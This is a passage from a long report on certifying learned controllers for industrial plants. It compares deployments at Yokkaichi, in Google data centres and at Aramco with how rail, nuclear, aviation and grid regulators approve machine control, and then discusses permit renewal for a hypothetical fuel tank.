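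When the team closed the loop, the commands went directly into that control system. PTQ describes the FKDPP hardware as a separate station that exchanges data with the control system through OPC, a standard industrial interface. Rule-based limits restricted the commands. The plant's existing alarms stayed in service, as did its interlocks, which block an action unless specified conditions are met. Operators could switch the controller off, and the companies had planned how to respond if it malfunctioned. Like the tank's controller, this one was outside the safety function.

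The closed-loop trial ran for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials, told Yokogawa's 2026 user conference that nobody took over manually and that the column made no off-specification product. Five weeks without a dangerous failure would rule out only failure rates above one in 12 days, and all five weeks were in winter. After a maintenance shutdown, the trial continued for most of a year, during which the outside temperature varied by about 40°C. On 30 March 2023, Yokogawa (2023) announced that the plant had formally adopted the controller. By 2026, according to Sakura, it had run for more than four years without problems related to the model.

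Four years of continuous operation without a dangerous failure would rule out a rate above about one every 16 months, provided the controller had not changed. However, Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* reports that a new version started work in April 2022, after the maintenance shutdown. But the 2023 announcement lists as a benefit that the same model could stay in use after engineers modified the plant during a shutdown. The two accounts may refer to different shutdowns. A certifier would need the version number and date of every change to know which hours to count.

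The controller reportedly cut the steam used to maintain the liquid level, and the related carbon dioxide emissions, by 40% compared with manual control. The figure doesn't include the plant's other steam use. Part of the saving may come from automation in general, since plant staff say a person can't operate both valves at once.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from the vendor or its customer. The closest thing to an independent source is *Summary of Reliability Assessment Practical Examples* (2021), a Japanese government document from the Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes. It describes the controller when it was still advisory. The document requires the controller's outputs to stay within the equipment's safe operating range, and lists a year of real plant data for testing. But it sets the required accuracy only at "a certain level or higher",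 and without a number nobody can check whether the controller meets it.

The industry ministry also subsidised the trial, and a leader from each company had served on the committee that wrote the ministry's guidelines for assessing AI reliability in plants. That overlap is understandable because the field was new. According to *プラント保安分野のAI導入促進の取り組み*, a briefing from Japan's labour ministry (MHLW) on promoting AI in plant safety, the lack of a system for such assessments had been one of the main reasons for slow adoption. Still, nobody outside the project has published an assessment of the column.

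### Google's cooling controllers

Google began with recommendations for cooling its data centres. *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) describes neural networks trained on past readings from thousands of sensors. One group of networks predicted the ratio of the building's total energy use to the energy its computers used. Others predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, to keep the recommendations within operating limits.

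Evans and Gao reported that energy use fell 40% for cooling and 15% for everything except the computers. These figures are consistent if cooling accounted for about three eighths of the non-computing energy. Their chart of one typical day shows the energy ratio falling when the recommendations were switched on and rising when they were switched off. Switching them on and off is a good test because the equipment stays the same, but one day can't show what happens in other weather.

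Operators found that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision, and asked whether the system could save the same energy without manual work. In *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, Gamble and Gao (2018) announced that the system now controlled the cooling directly, under operators' supervision. Every five minutes, it chose the actions that it predicted would use the least energy while meeting its safety constraints.

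Google used eight safety mechanisms. The system discarded low-confidence actions and checked the rest against limits that the operators had set, and the data centre's local control system checked them again. Google monitored the system continuously for violations and provided an automatic switch to a neutral state. It also made transfers smooth to avoid abrupt changes in the equipment. The cloud system and the plant stayed in constant communication, conventional rules served as a backup, and operators could override any action. Google also kept the system within a narrower operating range than it might have allowed, and accepted smaller savings.

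The reported saving in energy per unit of cooling rose from 12% at launch to about 30% after nine months. The baseline is the data centres' performance before AI control, so changes in weather or equipment could account for part of the saving. The 30% also isn't comparable with the 40% from 2016, because Google measured the two differently. Neither figure is evidence about safety. Gamble and Gao don't give the number of overrides or switches to the neutral state.

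Sources disagree about whether this was reinforcement learning. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) says it was, while *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count it as such unless a public primary source rules out predictive control. The label matters little to a certifier, because either way the system's actions depend on trained networks that need testing.

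Luo and colleagues, from DeepMind, Google and the building-management company Trane, then tried a similar method at two other sites, a university's cooling plant and a mixed-use building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. The learned controller and Trane's conventional one mostly alternated days for three months at each site. They excluded the two hours after each switch and compared only hours with similar outside temperatures and cooling demand. The learned controller saved about 9% at the university and 13% at the mixed-use building. Trane's controller had been tuned beforehand, so this was a harder test than a comparison with an average building.

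This is the best comparison of these cases, but the controller would be hard to certify. It retrained every day and sometimes tried actions to learn from them, and engineers fixed software during the trial. Three months of alternating days therefore provided only about 45 days of control, with a slightly different controller each day.

Writing the limits was also difficult. The controller had to satisfy 59 constraints on its commands and 24 on the resulting measurements, and the building managers had never needed to state their requirements so exactly. Sometimes the constraints conflicted and left no permitted command. Others stopped the learned controller from doing things that the conventional one did routinely, so the team relaxed them. Some were so tight that both controllers broke them. A depot can find such mistakes in shadow mode by checking its existing PID loop against the new limits.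 If it has to relax a limit later, it should treat this as a change to the operating envelope and repeat the gate.

The team also found stuck sensors and mismatched units, and it paused one of the experiments for part of August. The 2026 survey describes the evidence for reinforcement learning in commercial cooling as coming from two live field experiments rather than a broad, lasting rollout.

### Larger process plants

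ENEOS Corporation, which belongs to the same group as ENEOS Materials, has developed a different controller with the Japanese AI company Preferred Networks. The controller ran a butadiene extraction unit at the Kawasaki refinery for two consecutive days, according to Preferred Networks' *ENEOS and PFN Succeed in Autonomous Operation of Petrochemical Plant Using AI* (2021). It began continuous operation in January 2023, according to Preferred Networks' *ENEOS and PFN Begin Continuous Operation of AI-Based Autonomous Petrochemical Plant System* (2023).

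A year later, the companies extended the approach to a unit that distils crude oil. Indian Chemical News' *Eneos and PFN commences world's first AI-based autonomous operation* (2024) reports that the controller monitors 24 key factors and adjusts 13 valves at the same time. ENEOS's *Automatic plant operation by Artificial Intelligence (AI)* lists 930 sensors and says that both units run more economically and stably than under manual control. An operator watching this controller has 13 valves to follow, compared with two at Yokkaichi.

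In the Kawasaki design that the Liaison Council describes, the controller should report when the plant is in an "unknown field", outside the conditions covered by its training, and the developers have to limit how often it wrongly reports familiar conditions. This could warn the tank's operator of an unusual delivery. It might not catch a frozen gauge, though, because a constant reading of 13.00 m looks like an ordinary level.

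Yokogawa has also extended its own approach to a larger plant. Yokogawa (2025) announced in October that several coordinated FKDPP controllers were running the acid gas removal unit at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. The unit uses a liquid called an amine to remove hydrogen sulphide and carbon dioxide from natural gas. The companies trained the controllers on a simulator, connected them to the existing control and safety functions, and introduced them across the unit in three phases. Yokogawa reports 10% to 15% less amine and steam use and about 5% less power use, but calls these initial results and says a detailed evaluation is under way.

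When a plant phases in several controllers, one that changes the amine flow also changes the operating conditions for the next, a problem that a single column doesn't have. Each phase therefore needs tests of the earlier controllers as well as the new one, because the plant now behaves differently.

In the trade magazine POWER, Gerhard Koch of Siemens Energy describes a Norwegian offshore oil and gas project that plans to begin with AI that gives recommendations to planners and operators. He argues that human operators should retain final authority. In the long run, the project aims for a high degree of autonomous operation. The platforms are due to start production in 2027, so there are no operating results yet. The advisory stage also depends on operators having time to assess and carry out the recommendations, which Google's operators found too much work.

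### How operators can spoil a trial

The accounts of these trials describe operators' reactions but don't measure them. This is a serious gap, because an operator can make a poor controller look good or prevent anyone from learning whether a good one works.

**Approving without checking.** An operator who gets a recommendation every 15 minutes sees 48 in a 12-hour shift. After a few hundred good ones, checking the next can feel like wasted effort. The depot can look for skipped checks by timing decisions. Comparing the tank's two gauges takes 5 minutes, so an operator who accepts a recommendation after ten seconds hasn't compared them. The depot can also test operators directly by inserting deliberate errors into the recommendations, though operators who know about the test may check more carefully than they would later. The depot should therefore spread the errors over the whole stage and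 model them on mistakes the controller made in simulation.

Unfamiliar commands are harder for operators to judge because they have little experience to draw on. Staff at Yokkaichi say that FKDPP sometimes works the valves in ways that humans would never think of, and a Google operator was impressed when the cooling system used winter conditions to produce colder water than normal. If operators refuse everything unfamiliar, they can't find out what the controller adds, but if they accept it on trust, they no longer provide a check. The tank's recommendations come with a predicted level so that an operator who can't judge a command can still see whether the last prediction was right, and stop the trial if the predictions start to drift.

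During the 35 days at Yokkaichi, operators phoned a member of the production team several times to ask whether they could stop the controller. Yokogawa presents this as early nervousness that later passed. The calls may be a good sign, since they show that people were watching. But an operator who asks permission may be unsure of their authority to act, and a trial that aims for 35 unbroken days gives everyone a reason to wait. Operators never took over manually, partly because of how those calls went. A certifier would want a record of what the operator saw before each call, what answer they received and what the column did next.

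Suppose cautious operators at the tank stop 10 of the 25 fills at 13.50 m. Even if the controller completes the other 15 without a failure, the upper bound on its failure rate rises from 11% to 18%. Those 15 are probably also the easier fills, because operators tend to stop a fill when something looks odd. The lowered target reduces this problem by making it safe for operators to wait. They must still have an unconditional right to stop, so the depot should thank them for stopping a fill and extend the trial to replace it.

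Operators who only watch for a year may lose practice and be slower to take over, and the safety argument still depends on them in the supervised stages. The depot can have them fill the tank by hand in one delivery out of five. This keeps them in practice during the trial and lets the depot compare manual and learned control under current conditions, much as the alternating days did in Luo and colleagues' experiments.

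### Comparing the cases with what a certifier needs

| Evidence | Yokkaichi column | Google data centres | Luo and colleagues' two sites | Fadhili gas plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compared with | Manual control | Performance before AI control | Tuned conventional controller on alternating days | Baseline not given |
| Version | New version in April 2022 | Improved as data accumulated | Retrained every day | Not given |
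| Human intervention | No takeover in 35 days; calls asking to stop | Override available; no count | One pause | "Significant decrease"; no count |
| Safety limits | No count of interlock trips or altered commands | No count of switches to the neutral state | Broken about as often as under the conventional controller | No count |
| Reported by | Vendor and customer | Developer and owner, in the same company | Developers and equipment provider | Vendor and customer |

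The companies measured savings more carefully than safety, probably because savings persuade customers to buy. A certifier would first ask how often the safety limits changed a command, because the tank's risk calculation depends on how often its controller needs the shutdown. The record at Yokkaichi does not show whether the controller ran into its limits every day or never approached them. Plant control systems can log alarms and altered commands, so reporting them per 1,000 operating hours should take little extra work.

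A certifier should also count the different conditions the controller has faced. A year of operation at Yokkaichi usefully included summer heat and winter cold, but temperature is only one source of difficulty. The published results don't list sensor failures or lost connections while the controller was in charge. If there were none, the certifier should ask the plant to simulate some with an operator present.

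The cases support closed-loop operation with people available more strongly than anything beyond it. Operators at Yokkaichi kept monitoring the column and could return to conventional control, and Google's operators supervised the cooling system. On the tank's scale, both cases are supervised operation or, at most, on-call operation. Reports of little or no intervention don't show what would happen if nobody could intervene.

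A company also chose to publicise each of these cases. A plant that abandons a trial has little reason to announce it, so the published cases can't show what share of trials fail or why. A regulator could fix this by having operators register each trial and its gates before the trial starts, and report the result even if the controller never gets past advisory mode.

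## How rail, nuclear power, aviation and electricity grids grant machine control

A company can largely decide how much control to give a program that cools its data centre. It also needs a public authority's agreement to give a program control of a metro train, a reactor or an airliner. Companies that run power grids must meet reliability standards. Machines already act without a human in parts of these sectors, but they follow rules that engineers wrote. Nuclear and aviation regulators have begun to work out what they would require of a learned controller, so far mostly in reviews, guidance and proposals.

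### Rail: metros without drivers

Metros automated driving gradually. On London's Victoria line, which opened in 1968, trains drove themselves between stations while an operator in the cab closed the doors and started each departure. Lille opened a metro with no staff on board in 1983, and Paris followed with Line 14 in 1998. Engineers had designed both lines for driverless trains. Converting an old line is harder because passengers keep using it during the work.

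RATP converted Paris Metro Line 1 to driverless operation in stages. The line opened in 1900, has 25 stations and was carrying around 700,000 people on a working day at the time. RATP first fitted platform doors between 2009 and 2011, working mostly at night while trains with drivers ran by day. It tested the new trains and control system outside passenger hours. The first driverless trains entered service on 3 November 2011, running alongside trains with drivers, and driverless trains replaced all of the older ones over the next 13 months.

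RATP had no advisory stage like the tank's. Drivers on Line 1 had supervised an older automatic driving system since the 1970s, so staff and passengers were used to trains that drove themselves. But those decades gave no evidence about the new equipment, so the night tests and the year of mixed operation mattered. Each step was also useful by itself. Platform doors, for example, protect passengers whether a person or a machine drives the train.

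In France, the prefect, who represents the state in each region, authorises a new or substantially changed metro system. The operator submits a preliminary safety file before the main work starts and a full one before the system carries passengers, each with a report from an independent assessor. A national technical service advises the prefect. Permission therefore comes in stages, in the paperwork as well as on the track, and one authority reviews the trains, signalling and platforms together.

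That authority can check the logic because it is fixed. A modern metro has one function that drives the train and another, built to a much higher safety standard, that stops it from going too far or too fast. The protective function gives each train a point it must not pass and continually compares the distance left with the distance needed to stop. For a train at 20 metres a second whose brakes take 2 seconds to apply and then slow it by at least 1 metre per second every second, that distance is

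20 × 2 + 20² / (2 × 1) = 240 m

The brakes come on if less than 240 m remains, and the train also stops if the radio messages stop. An assessor can check the formula on paper and verify the braking figure by testing it on a wet track.

Controllers that follow fixed rules can still fail. In March 2019, engineers in Hong Kong were testing a new signalling system at night, without passengers, when two trains collided after control switched to a backup computer. That June, a driverless train in Yokohama left its terminus backwards and hit the buffers, injuring more than a dozen people. A broken wire had kept the command to change direction from reaching the motors, so they stayed set to the old direction. The line had run without drivers since the 1990s, but its long clean record had not ruled out a simple electrical fault that nobody had designed for.

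Line 1's safety record is hard to interpret because the conversion added platform doors at the same time as it removed drivers. Doors keep people from falling or jumping onto the track, so anyone comparing accidents before and after 2011 would wrongly attribute lives saved by the doors to the software. A fairer comparison would be with lines that have both doors and drivers.

Metros are also unattended only in some respects. Nobody has to step in to prevent a collision, but control-centre staff watch the line, talk to passengers and send someone to a train that can't move. A stopped train is usually safe, but not if it is on fire in a tunnel, so the safety case has to cover evacuation. On the scale used for the tank, collision protection is unattended and evacuation is at best on-call.

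On an open railway, a driver or an automatic system also has to notice obstacles such as a car on a level crossing or a fallen tree. Engineers can write a formula for stopping distance but not for what counts as an obstacle, so developers train networks on camera and laser data instead. A train travelling at 160 km/h and braking at 0.7 m/s² needs about 1.4 km to stop, so the network has to recognise the car from at least that far away. False alarms are also a problem, because a system that examines ten images a second and wrongly reports an obstacle in one image in a million would stop the train unnecessarily about every 28 hours.

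Drivers often can't see 1.4 km ahead either, and the railway relies on barriers and fences to keep the track clear. So a regulator must decide whether a learned system needs to match a driver or detect everything a driver would miss. Somebody would have to measure how often drivers see an obstacle in time before the regulator could use the first test, even though it seems the easier one.

The mining company Rio Tinto has run driverless iron-ore trains on open lines in Western Australia since 2018, with the national rail safety regulator's approval. These lines have level crossings, but they carry no passengers and run through very thinly populated country, so they avoid most of the situations that make driverless operation difficult on open lines.

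### Nuclear power: rules written around an operator

In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses both reactors and their operators. Its rules have long required a licensed operator to be at the controls whenever a power reactor is running, and have allowed only licensed operators to manipulate those controls. The reactor protection system may still shut the reactor down without human approval, because this moves the plant towards its safe state, but a person is responsible for raising the power.

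The NRC's 2024 review found its regulations and guides generally sufficient for AI. The review drew on work by the Southwest Research Institute. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the institute asked whether AI could be used within each guide's scope, whether the guide was flexible enough to allow AI, and whether it gave enough guidance to evaluate AI. The institute found potential gaps in 71 of the more than 500 guides and sorted the gaps into eight categories.

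Several of the gaps arise because some guides imply that an operator or technician carries out an action that an AI system could take. The largest category is periodic testing, monitoring and reporting, which the guides treat as manual tasks. Guides on control rooms describe how to keep radiation low and the air breathable. If nobody worked there, the same measures might still be needed to protect equipment. Training guides don't settle whether operators should still practise tasks that a machine has taken over, or whether the machine needs a switch that hands control back to them.

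These gaps are smaller obstacles than they sound. According to Nuclear Engineering International, most of the regulations themselves require that an action be completed without requiring a human to do it. The NRC also generally leaves the method of calculation open. The exceptions are models of emergency core cooling and of fracture toughness (how well steel resists cracking), which must be based on physics, so a network trained only on plant data would not qualify for either.

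But even where a rule permits a learned controller, inspectors need a way to judge it. The institute found that guides on safety software were adequate for what they covered but might need additions. It suggested writing new guides on issues common to many topics instead of adding a paragraph on AI to each old one. It also said a fail-safe design should detect inputs very different from the training data, detect abnormal outputs, and correct errors or stop them from spreading. For the tank, comparing the gauge with the flow meter would be one such check.

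The NRC held its seventh AI workshop on 15 September 2026. The advance programme in the NRC's *Data Science and Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Applications Workshops* listed updates on regulatory readiness and research. By November, the NRC's public position had not changed since the 2024 review, and it was leaving questions about particular applications to future work. Learned reactor controllers are therefore not banned in general, but a company has no dedicated route for getting one approved. It would have to argue its case under the existing rules, starting with those on who may operate the controls.

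Few companies seem ready to try using a learned controller to run a reactor. At the NRC's symposium in March 2026, no talk had reactor control in its title, and many of the speakers covered documents, licensing work or AI assistants for staff. The previous year's workshop included a talk on autonomous operation of advanced reactors, and the NRC has worked with two national laboratories on a trial safety analysis of a system that uses machine learning to monitor equipment. It is also working with France and Germany on a framework for using and evaluating language-processing AI in nuclear oversight. The American part of that project analyses reports of past events, with experts making the judgements. All of this work is useful, but a system that sorts reports never requires a reactor's shutdown system to act.

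#### What happened at PUR-1

The closest anyone has come to a learned reactor controller was at Purdue University in Indiana. The university's *At the nation's only all-digital nuclear reactor, engineers conduct the first experiments* (2026) describes its reactor, PUR-1, as the only one licensed by the NRC with fully digital instruments and controls. The reactor dates from 1962 and went digital in 2019. Its supervisor says the old equipment could measure the power to within perhaps 5%, and the new equipment to within a fraction of a watt. That precision matters for a controller that has to smooth out small fluctuations.

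PUR-1 produces about as much power as ten microwave ovens use, or roughly 10 kilowatts. A large power station reactor produces about 300,000 times as much heat.

Idaho National Laboratory's *Researchers achieve remote, autonomous power control of a research reactor* (2026) reports that a team from the laboratory, Purdue and the University of Illinois adjusted the power of a reactor in Indiana from Idaho in real time. The system linked the reactor to computers in Idaho and a cloud service in Virginia. It calculated movements for an auxiliary control rod and sent them to the reactor, and nobody at the site moved a rod by hand. The reactor's own safety systems could override its commands throughout.

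In the first part of the experiment, an automatic digital control loop adjusted the power, and nothing in Idaho National Laboratory's description suggests that this loop was learned. In the second, the team made the loop "further autonomous" with a reinforcement learning model, whose role is less clear. The laboratory places the model in software that simulates the reactor's physics, while Nuclear News' *Researchers demonstrate remote real-time adjustment of PUR-1 reactor* (2026) describes the model itself as simulating that physics. These descriptions don't establish whether the model chose the rod's position or only predicted the reactor's behaviour for a conventional loop.

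Purdue's account does not establish what commanded the rod. Its article, published three days before Idaho National Laboratory's announcement, covers the reactor's digital twin, a simulation that receives live measurements and uses AI to make predictions. The article treats remote operation as something to explore for future reactors and does not mention the power adjustment or a learned controller. Purdue's associate reactor director, quoted by the laboratory, says that the work expands the experiments possible at PUR-1 but does not identify the source of the command.

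A certifier should therefore count PUR-1 as evidence that a remote automatic loop can adjust a small reactor, but should ask for documents before accepting that a learned controller did so. Those documents would show what issued each rod command, how many hours each part of the experiment ran, what limits applied to the rod's movement, and how the system responded when the connection to Idaho or Virginia dropped.

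Like the tank's flow controller, the loop worked alongside an independent safety system that could overrule it. Idaho National Laboratory says this arrangement is in line with NRC requirements. The loop was also limited to an auxiliary rod. Purdue's researchers would like to cut costs by overseeing several small reactors from one remote control room. The number of reactors that could need help at once would then matter as much as how well each controller works, as it did for the on-call operator with three tanks.

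### Aviation: a regulator plans for Level 3

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has gone further than the NRC in describing what it would want from a learned system with no human in control. Its paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities sets out four levels, 0 to 3 (EASA, 2026). EASA divides Levels 1 to 3 into sub-levels, according to mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post summarising the opening chapters of the agency's latest concept paper.

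| EASA level | Who decides and acts | Closest level for the tank |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | AI gathers and analyses information in the background, with no link to a decision | None |
| 1A, 1B | AI improves what a person perceives (1A) or helps them choose (1B); the person decides | Advisory |
| 2A, 2B | AI can choose and carry out actions; a person oversees it and can override it. In 2A it serves the person's goal, and in 2B the two share a goal | Supervised closed loop |
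| 3A | AI has full authority; a person at a distance steps in when alerted | On-call closed loop |
| 3B | AI has full authority and no human is involved | Unattended |

These levels are more useful to a certifier than most scales borrowed from other industries, because the step from 3A to 3B depends on whether anyone is expected to answer an alert. The distinction between 2A and 2B is harder to check because it depends on whether a pilot and a program share a goal, which an inspector cannot trace the way they can trace who is able to move a valve.

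#### The 2025 proposal

EASA published its first proposed specifications for trustworthy AI on 10 November 2025, in response to the EU's AI Act. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation* reports that the specifications cover Levels 1 and 2, and both supervised learning (from labelled examples) and unsupervised learning (finding patterns in unlabelled data). The proposal also limits how critical a learned function may be and bars safety-related systems from continuing to learn in service.

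The 2025 proposal leaves reinforcement learning for later, so it excludes a controller trained that way even if the controller only gives advice. The training method can therefore matter to an applicant as much as the autonomy level. The ban on continued learning solves the problem of counting operating hours for a system that keeps changing, but it also means that any improvement has to go through change control, however good the new data are.

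According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, comments on the proposal closed in March 2026, and EASA had not yet published its responses by September. A second proposal will apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation, and the specifications are not binding until then.

#### What Level 3 would require

EASA published Proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper on 3 June 2026 and invited comments until 12 August. The new issue adds reinforcement learning and Level 3. In its announcement, EASA (2026) wrote that Level 3 opens the way to operations in which the human user is remote or absent. A concept paper sets out what the agency might expect of applicants and has no legal force.

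The summary by mefby gives two objectives for overseeing a Level 3 system. Under remote oversight, a person far from the aircraft intervenes only when the system alerts them. Under delegated oversight, an independent "operational oversight system" replaces the human monitor. Every application also needs a full analysis of its safety, security and ethics. A separate set of objectives covers mitigating the safety risks of operating with little or no direct human oversight.

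With remote oversight, as at the tank's on-call level, the person can help only with faults that the system detects. Delegated oversight amounts to run-time assurance if the overseeing system follows fixed rules. If developers instead train a network to imitate a watchful pilot, they will need to certify two learned systems, which may both fail in the same unusual conditions. Either design would meet an objective that requires only a replacement for the human, so it matters more that the overseer is independent and follows a checkable rule than that it resembles a pilot.

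Delegated oversight may also not satisfy Article 14 of the AI Act, which is about oversight by people. EASA intends both forms to satisfy it, but a program that monitors another program is not obviously human oversight, even if people designed it and can read its log. EASA has some room for interpretation because the Act applies to aviation through the agency's own rules. An applicant for Level 3B would still be wise to keep a person who can inspect and stop the system, even if the safety case never relies on that person.

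EASA's conference paper leaves open who remains responsible for a decision under advanced automation, but suggests that authorities put the question to applicants. It also warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and asks whether the expected human role is realistic in abnormal conditions. These questions also apply to the tank. If an operator needs 15 minutes to stop a pipeline and a fault leaves only ten, the operator's role is not realistic.

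#### Evidence that the envelope has no gaps

Aviation regulators judge conventional software by tracing each part of the program to a requirement. That doesn't work for a trained network, so EASA relies on the operating envelope. The applicant can't explain every output by a rule, but can show that the system was working within the conditions for which its developers had trained and tested it. EASA accepts that nobody can test every possible input, and aims to keep the remaining uncertainty within known bounds.

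*From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) explains that EASA's earlier guidance for Levels 1 and 2 asks applicants to show that their data are representative and that no safety gaps exist inside the envelope. One suggested method splits the envelope into small boxes by dividing the range of each condition into parts, then checks how much data each box contains and how stable the model is there.

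As with formal proofs, the number of boxes soon becomes unmanageable. If a landing aid depends on ten conditions, such as visibility and sun angle, and the applicant divides each into ten parts, there are ten billion boxes, and test flights will leave nearly all of them empty. The applicant can combine conditions that don't affect each other or rule out impossible boxes, but has to justify doing so each time. The tank has an advantage because its list of conditions is short.

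For reinforcement learning, the material to assess includes the training scenarios as well as any recorded data. The simulator must therefore be assessed too, and an authority would have to ask for evidence that it behaves like the aircraft.

#### Credit for making flight safer

Safety assessments usually cover what happens when equipment fails and give no credit for accidents the equipment prevents. According to mefby, proposed Issue 03 would change this by allowing EASA to lower the required development assurance by one level if an applicant shows that an AI system makes operations safer overall. The reduction would not apply to the most catastrophic failures or take the level below a set minimum, and a dedicated board within EASA would decide whether to grant it.

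The case for lowering the assurance level is strong where the alternative is a tired pilot with no assistance, because demanding perfect evidence could keep a useful warning system out of the cockpit for years. However, a lower level means accepting less evidence about how the system itself fails in exchange for an estimate of its benefit. Before service, that estimate must come largely from simulation or from "shadow operations", which mefby says the paper would accept as a source of experience. Shadow operation can show that the system would have noticed a danger, but not how pilots would behave once they relied on it. It would be safer to grant the credit after a period of supervised use, and only to the version whose benefit was shown during that period.

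EASA itself maintains that AI must not lower the level of safety expected in aviation. The two positions are compatible if "safety" means the total risk of the flight, but they conflict if it means the reliability of each piece of equipment. An applicant needs to know which meaning the board will apply.

Learned systems in European aviation are still mostly at an early stage. In its 2024 concept paper, EASA partly applied its guidance to demonstration cases, including a camera-based landing guide, an automatic taxiing system developed with Boeing and a virtual co-pilot. EASA also noted that some applicants were returning to systems based on explicit knowledge because of aviation's high safety standards.

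### Electricity grids: fixed rules act, learned models advise

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes mandatory standards for the continent's high-voltage grid. The people who run that grid in real time must hold a NERC certificate, but the programs that advise them don't need one. A control room can therefore use an AI tool without a separate permit, as long as a certified operator makes the decisions.

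NERC's 2024 white paper on AI and machine learning in real-time operations is guidance, not a mandatory standard, and treats the technology mainly as support for operators. Grid companies already use learned models to forecast demand and the output of wind and solar farms. Agents that choose switching actions, like those in the power-network competitions, are still mostly used in research.

Grid operators have let machines act alone for decades. When lightning strikes a line, a protective relay detects the abnormal current and a circuit breaker disconnects the line, typically within about a tenth of a second, which is too fast for an operator to read an alarm. If the grid's frequency falls too far because demand exceeds generation, other relays automatically disconnect customers to prevent a wider collapse.

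On 9 August 2019, after a lightning strike in Britain, a wind farm, a gas power station and many small generators stopped supplying power within a short time. The frequency fell to 48.8 Hz, well below the normal 50, and relays cut off about a million customers. The frequency recovered within minutes, and people reconnected the supply in under an hour. The relays followed their rule and probably prevented something worse, but other conventional automation had faults. The wind farm's control system reacted badly to the disturbance, and some trains shut down at the low frequency and needed a technician to restart them.

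More complicated automatic actions need a review. In a remedial action scheme, equipment responds to a particular event, for example by disconnecting a power station when the loss of one line would overload another. Under NERC's standard, the owner must submit a new or functionally changed scheme to the regional reliability coordinator before using it. Planners re-evaluate the scheme at least every five years, and the owner must test it periodically and analyse each operation or failure. Most schemes must also tolerate the failure of any single component.

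A learned switching controller could in principle go through the same review, but this would be difficult for two reasons. Reviewers expect to know which event triggers which action, while a learned controller may respond to thousands of combinations of measurements. And if every retraining counts as a functional change, a controller that its owner retrains monthly would be under review continually. A controller that picks from a short list of approved actions, each with a written condition, would be easier to review.

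Grid companies treat relays and learned agents differently partly out of caution about AI, but also because the two do different jobs. A relay works from a few measurements and a fixed threshold and has one action available, and a person would be too slow to help. Choosing a new arrangement of substations takes information from a wide area and involves a huge number of options, but there are usually minutes to decide. An operator can check the recommendation in that time, so keeping one involved has little downside. Grid companies decided where to remove people based on whether a person could help, rather than on how well the machine makes decisions.

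Software that only informs or advises operators can still be dangerous. On 14 August 2003, alarm software at FirstEnergy, a power company in Ohio, failed without warning. The software did not control any power lines, but without its alarms, operators did not realise for well over an hour how badly their grid was deteriorating. By the end of the afternoon, about 50 million people in the United States and Canada had lost power. A forecast or recommendation from a learned model therefore needs an independent check whenever operators would act differently if it were wrong or missing.

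### Which features allowed the highest level

| Function | Who acts | Closed environment | Safe state | Fixed rules | Single authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metro collision protection | Machine alone | Yes, with platform doors | Stopped train | Yes | Yes |
| Emergency shutdown of a reactor | Machine alone | Yes | Shut down, with cooling | Yes | Yes |
| Raising a power reactor's output | Licensed operator | Yes | Shut down, with cooling | Partly | Yes |
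| Flying an airliner | Pilots, with automation | No | None before landing | Mostly | Shared with air traffic control |
| Disconnecting a faulty power line | Machine alone | No | Line disconnected | Yes | No, many owners |
| Rearranging the grid | Certified operator | No | None for the whole grid | No | No, many owners |

Fixed rules are the only feature fully present in every case where a machine acts alone. Relays, for example, disconnect power lines without human approval, even though the lines cross open country and belong to many companies. Hardly any learned controllers were available to approve when metros and grids were automated, so this pattern doesn't show that they could never reach the same level of autonomy. But regulators in these sectors have no precedent for approving one, and a developer can't cite the safety record of driverless metros as evidence that a learned controller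 is safe.

A closed environment and a single authority make machine control easier to approve, but they don't guarantee approval. A nuclear reactor has both, yet its operators must still be at the controls when its power increases. A closed environment leaves fewer situations to test, and because RATP controlled the track, trains and platforms, it could change all of them in one project. On an open railway or a shared grid, the company that wants automation may not own the level crossing or power station on which the automation's safety depends.

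The safe state seems to matter more, particularly whether the machine is allowed to move the system toward it or away from it. Regulators readily let machines stop a train, shut down a reactor or disconnect a line, because a mistaken stop usually loses money or interrupts service before it kills anyone. They give more scrutiny to actions that add energy or keep a process going. An aircraft in flight has no equivalent of the emergency brake, which is one reason EASA's Level 3 has to deal with problems that a metro can solve by stopping.

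The driverless metro is the closest match to the example tank. One depot can close the inlet of a fenced tank and reach a safe state within minutes, though it may need the pipeline company's help to stop the flow upstream. The metro also separates driving from collision protection, as the depot separates its flow controller from the cut-off at 14.83 m. The nearest rail equivalent of the depot's request to its regulator would be to replace a metro's driving function with a learned one and leave the collision protection unchanged.

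## Renewing, restricting and withdrawing permission

A regulator that lets a learned controller fill the tank approves one version of a program, on particular equipment, in stated conditions. All of these change. Valves wear and close more slowly, refineries alter their fuel, customers start collecting petrol at night, suppliers update the control computer's software, and engineers retrain the network. Each change weakens the evidence behind the permit, even if the controller has never made a mistake.

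The simplest protection is a permit that expires after a year unless the regulator renews it. To renew it, the depot has to show that the controller is still safe by reporting the valve's measured closing time, the number of gauge faults, every demand on the shutdown and the results of that year's operator drills. Nobody has to prove that the controller has become dangerous in order to stop it.

### Which changes need new evidence

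Many changes require action before the renewal date. A change that alters a number in the safety calculations, such as the valve's closing time, needs a new test. If it could alter how the controller or the operators behave on the real tank, it also needs a new trial. If it alters anything named in the certificate, such as the version, the product or the operating envelope, the certificate needs amending or replacing.

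Suppose the gauge that feeds the controller wears out, and its replacement can be wrong by 8 cm instead of 5. Two healthy gauges can now differ by 13 cm, so the depot has to raise the old limit of 10 cm, which would sometimes close the inlet for no reason. An engineer also has to repeat the proof for the two-unit network. The larger error raises the proven maximum level from 13.95 to 13.98 m, which is still below the 14.00 m limit. If the depot also uses the new type of gauge for the independent cut-off, it has to lower the cut-off from 14.83 to 14.80 m. None of this needs a new trial, because the controller is the same and its proof still holds.

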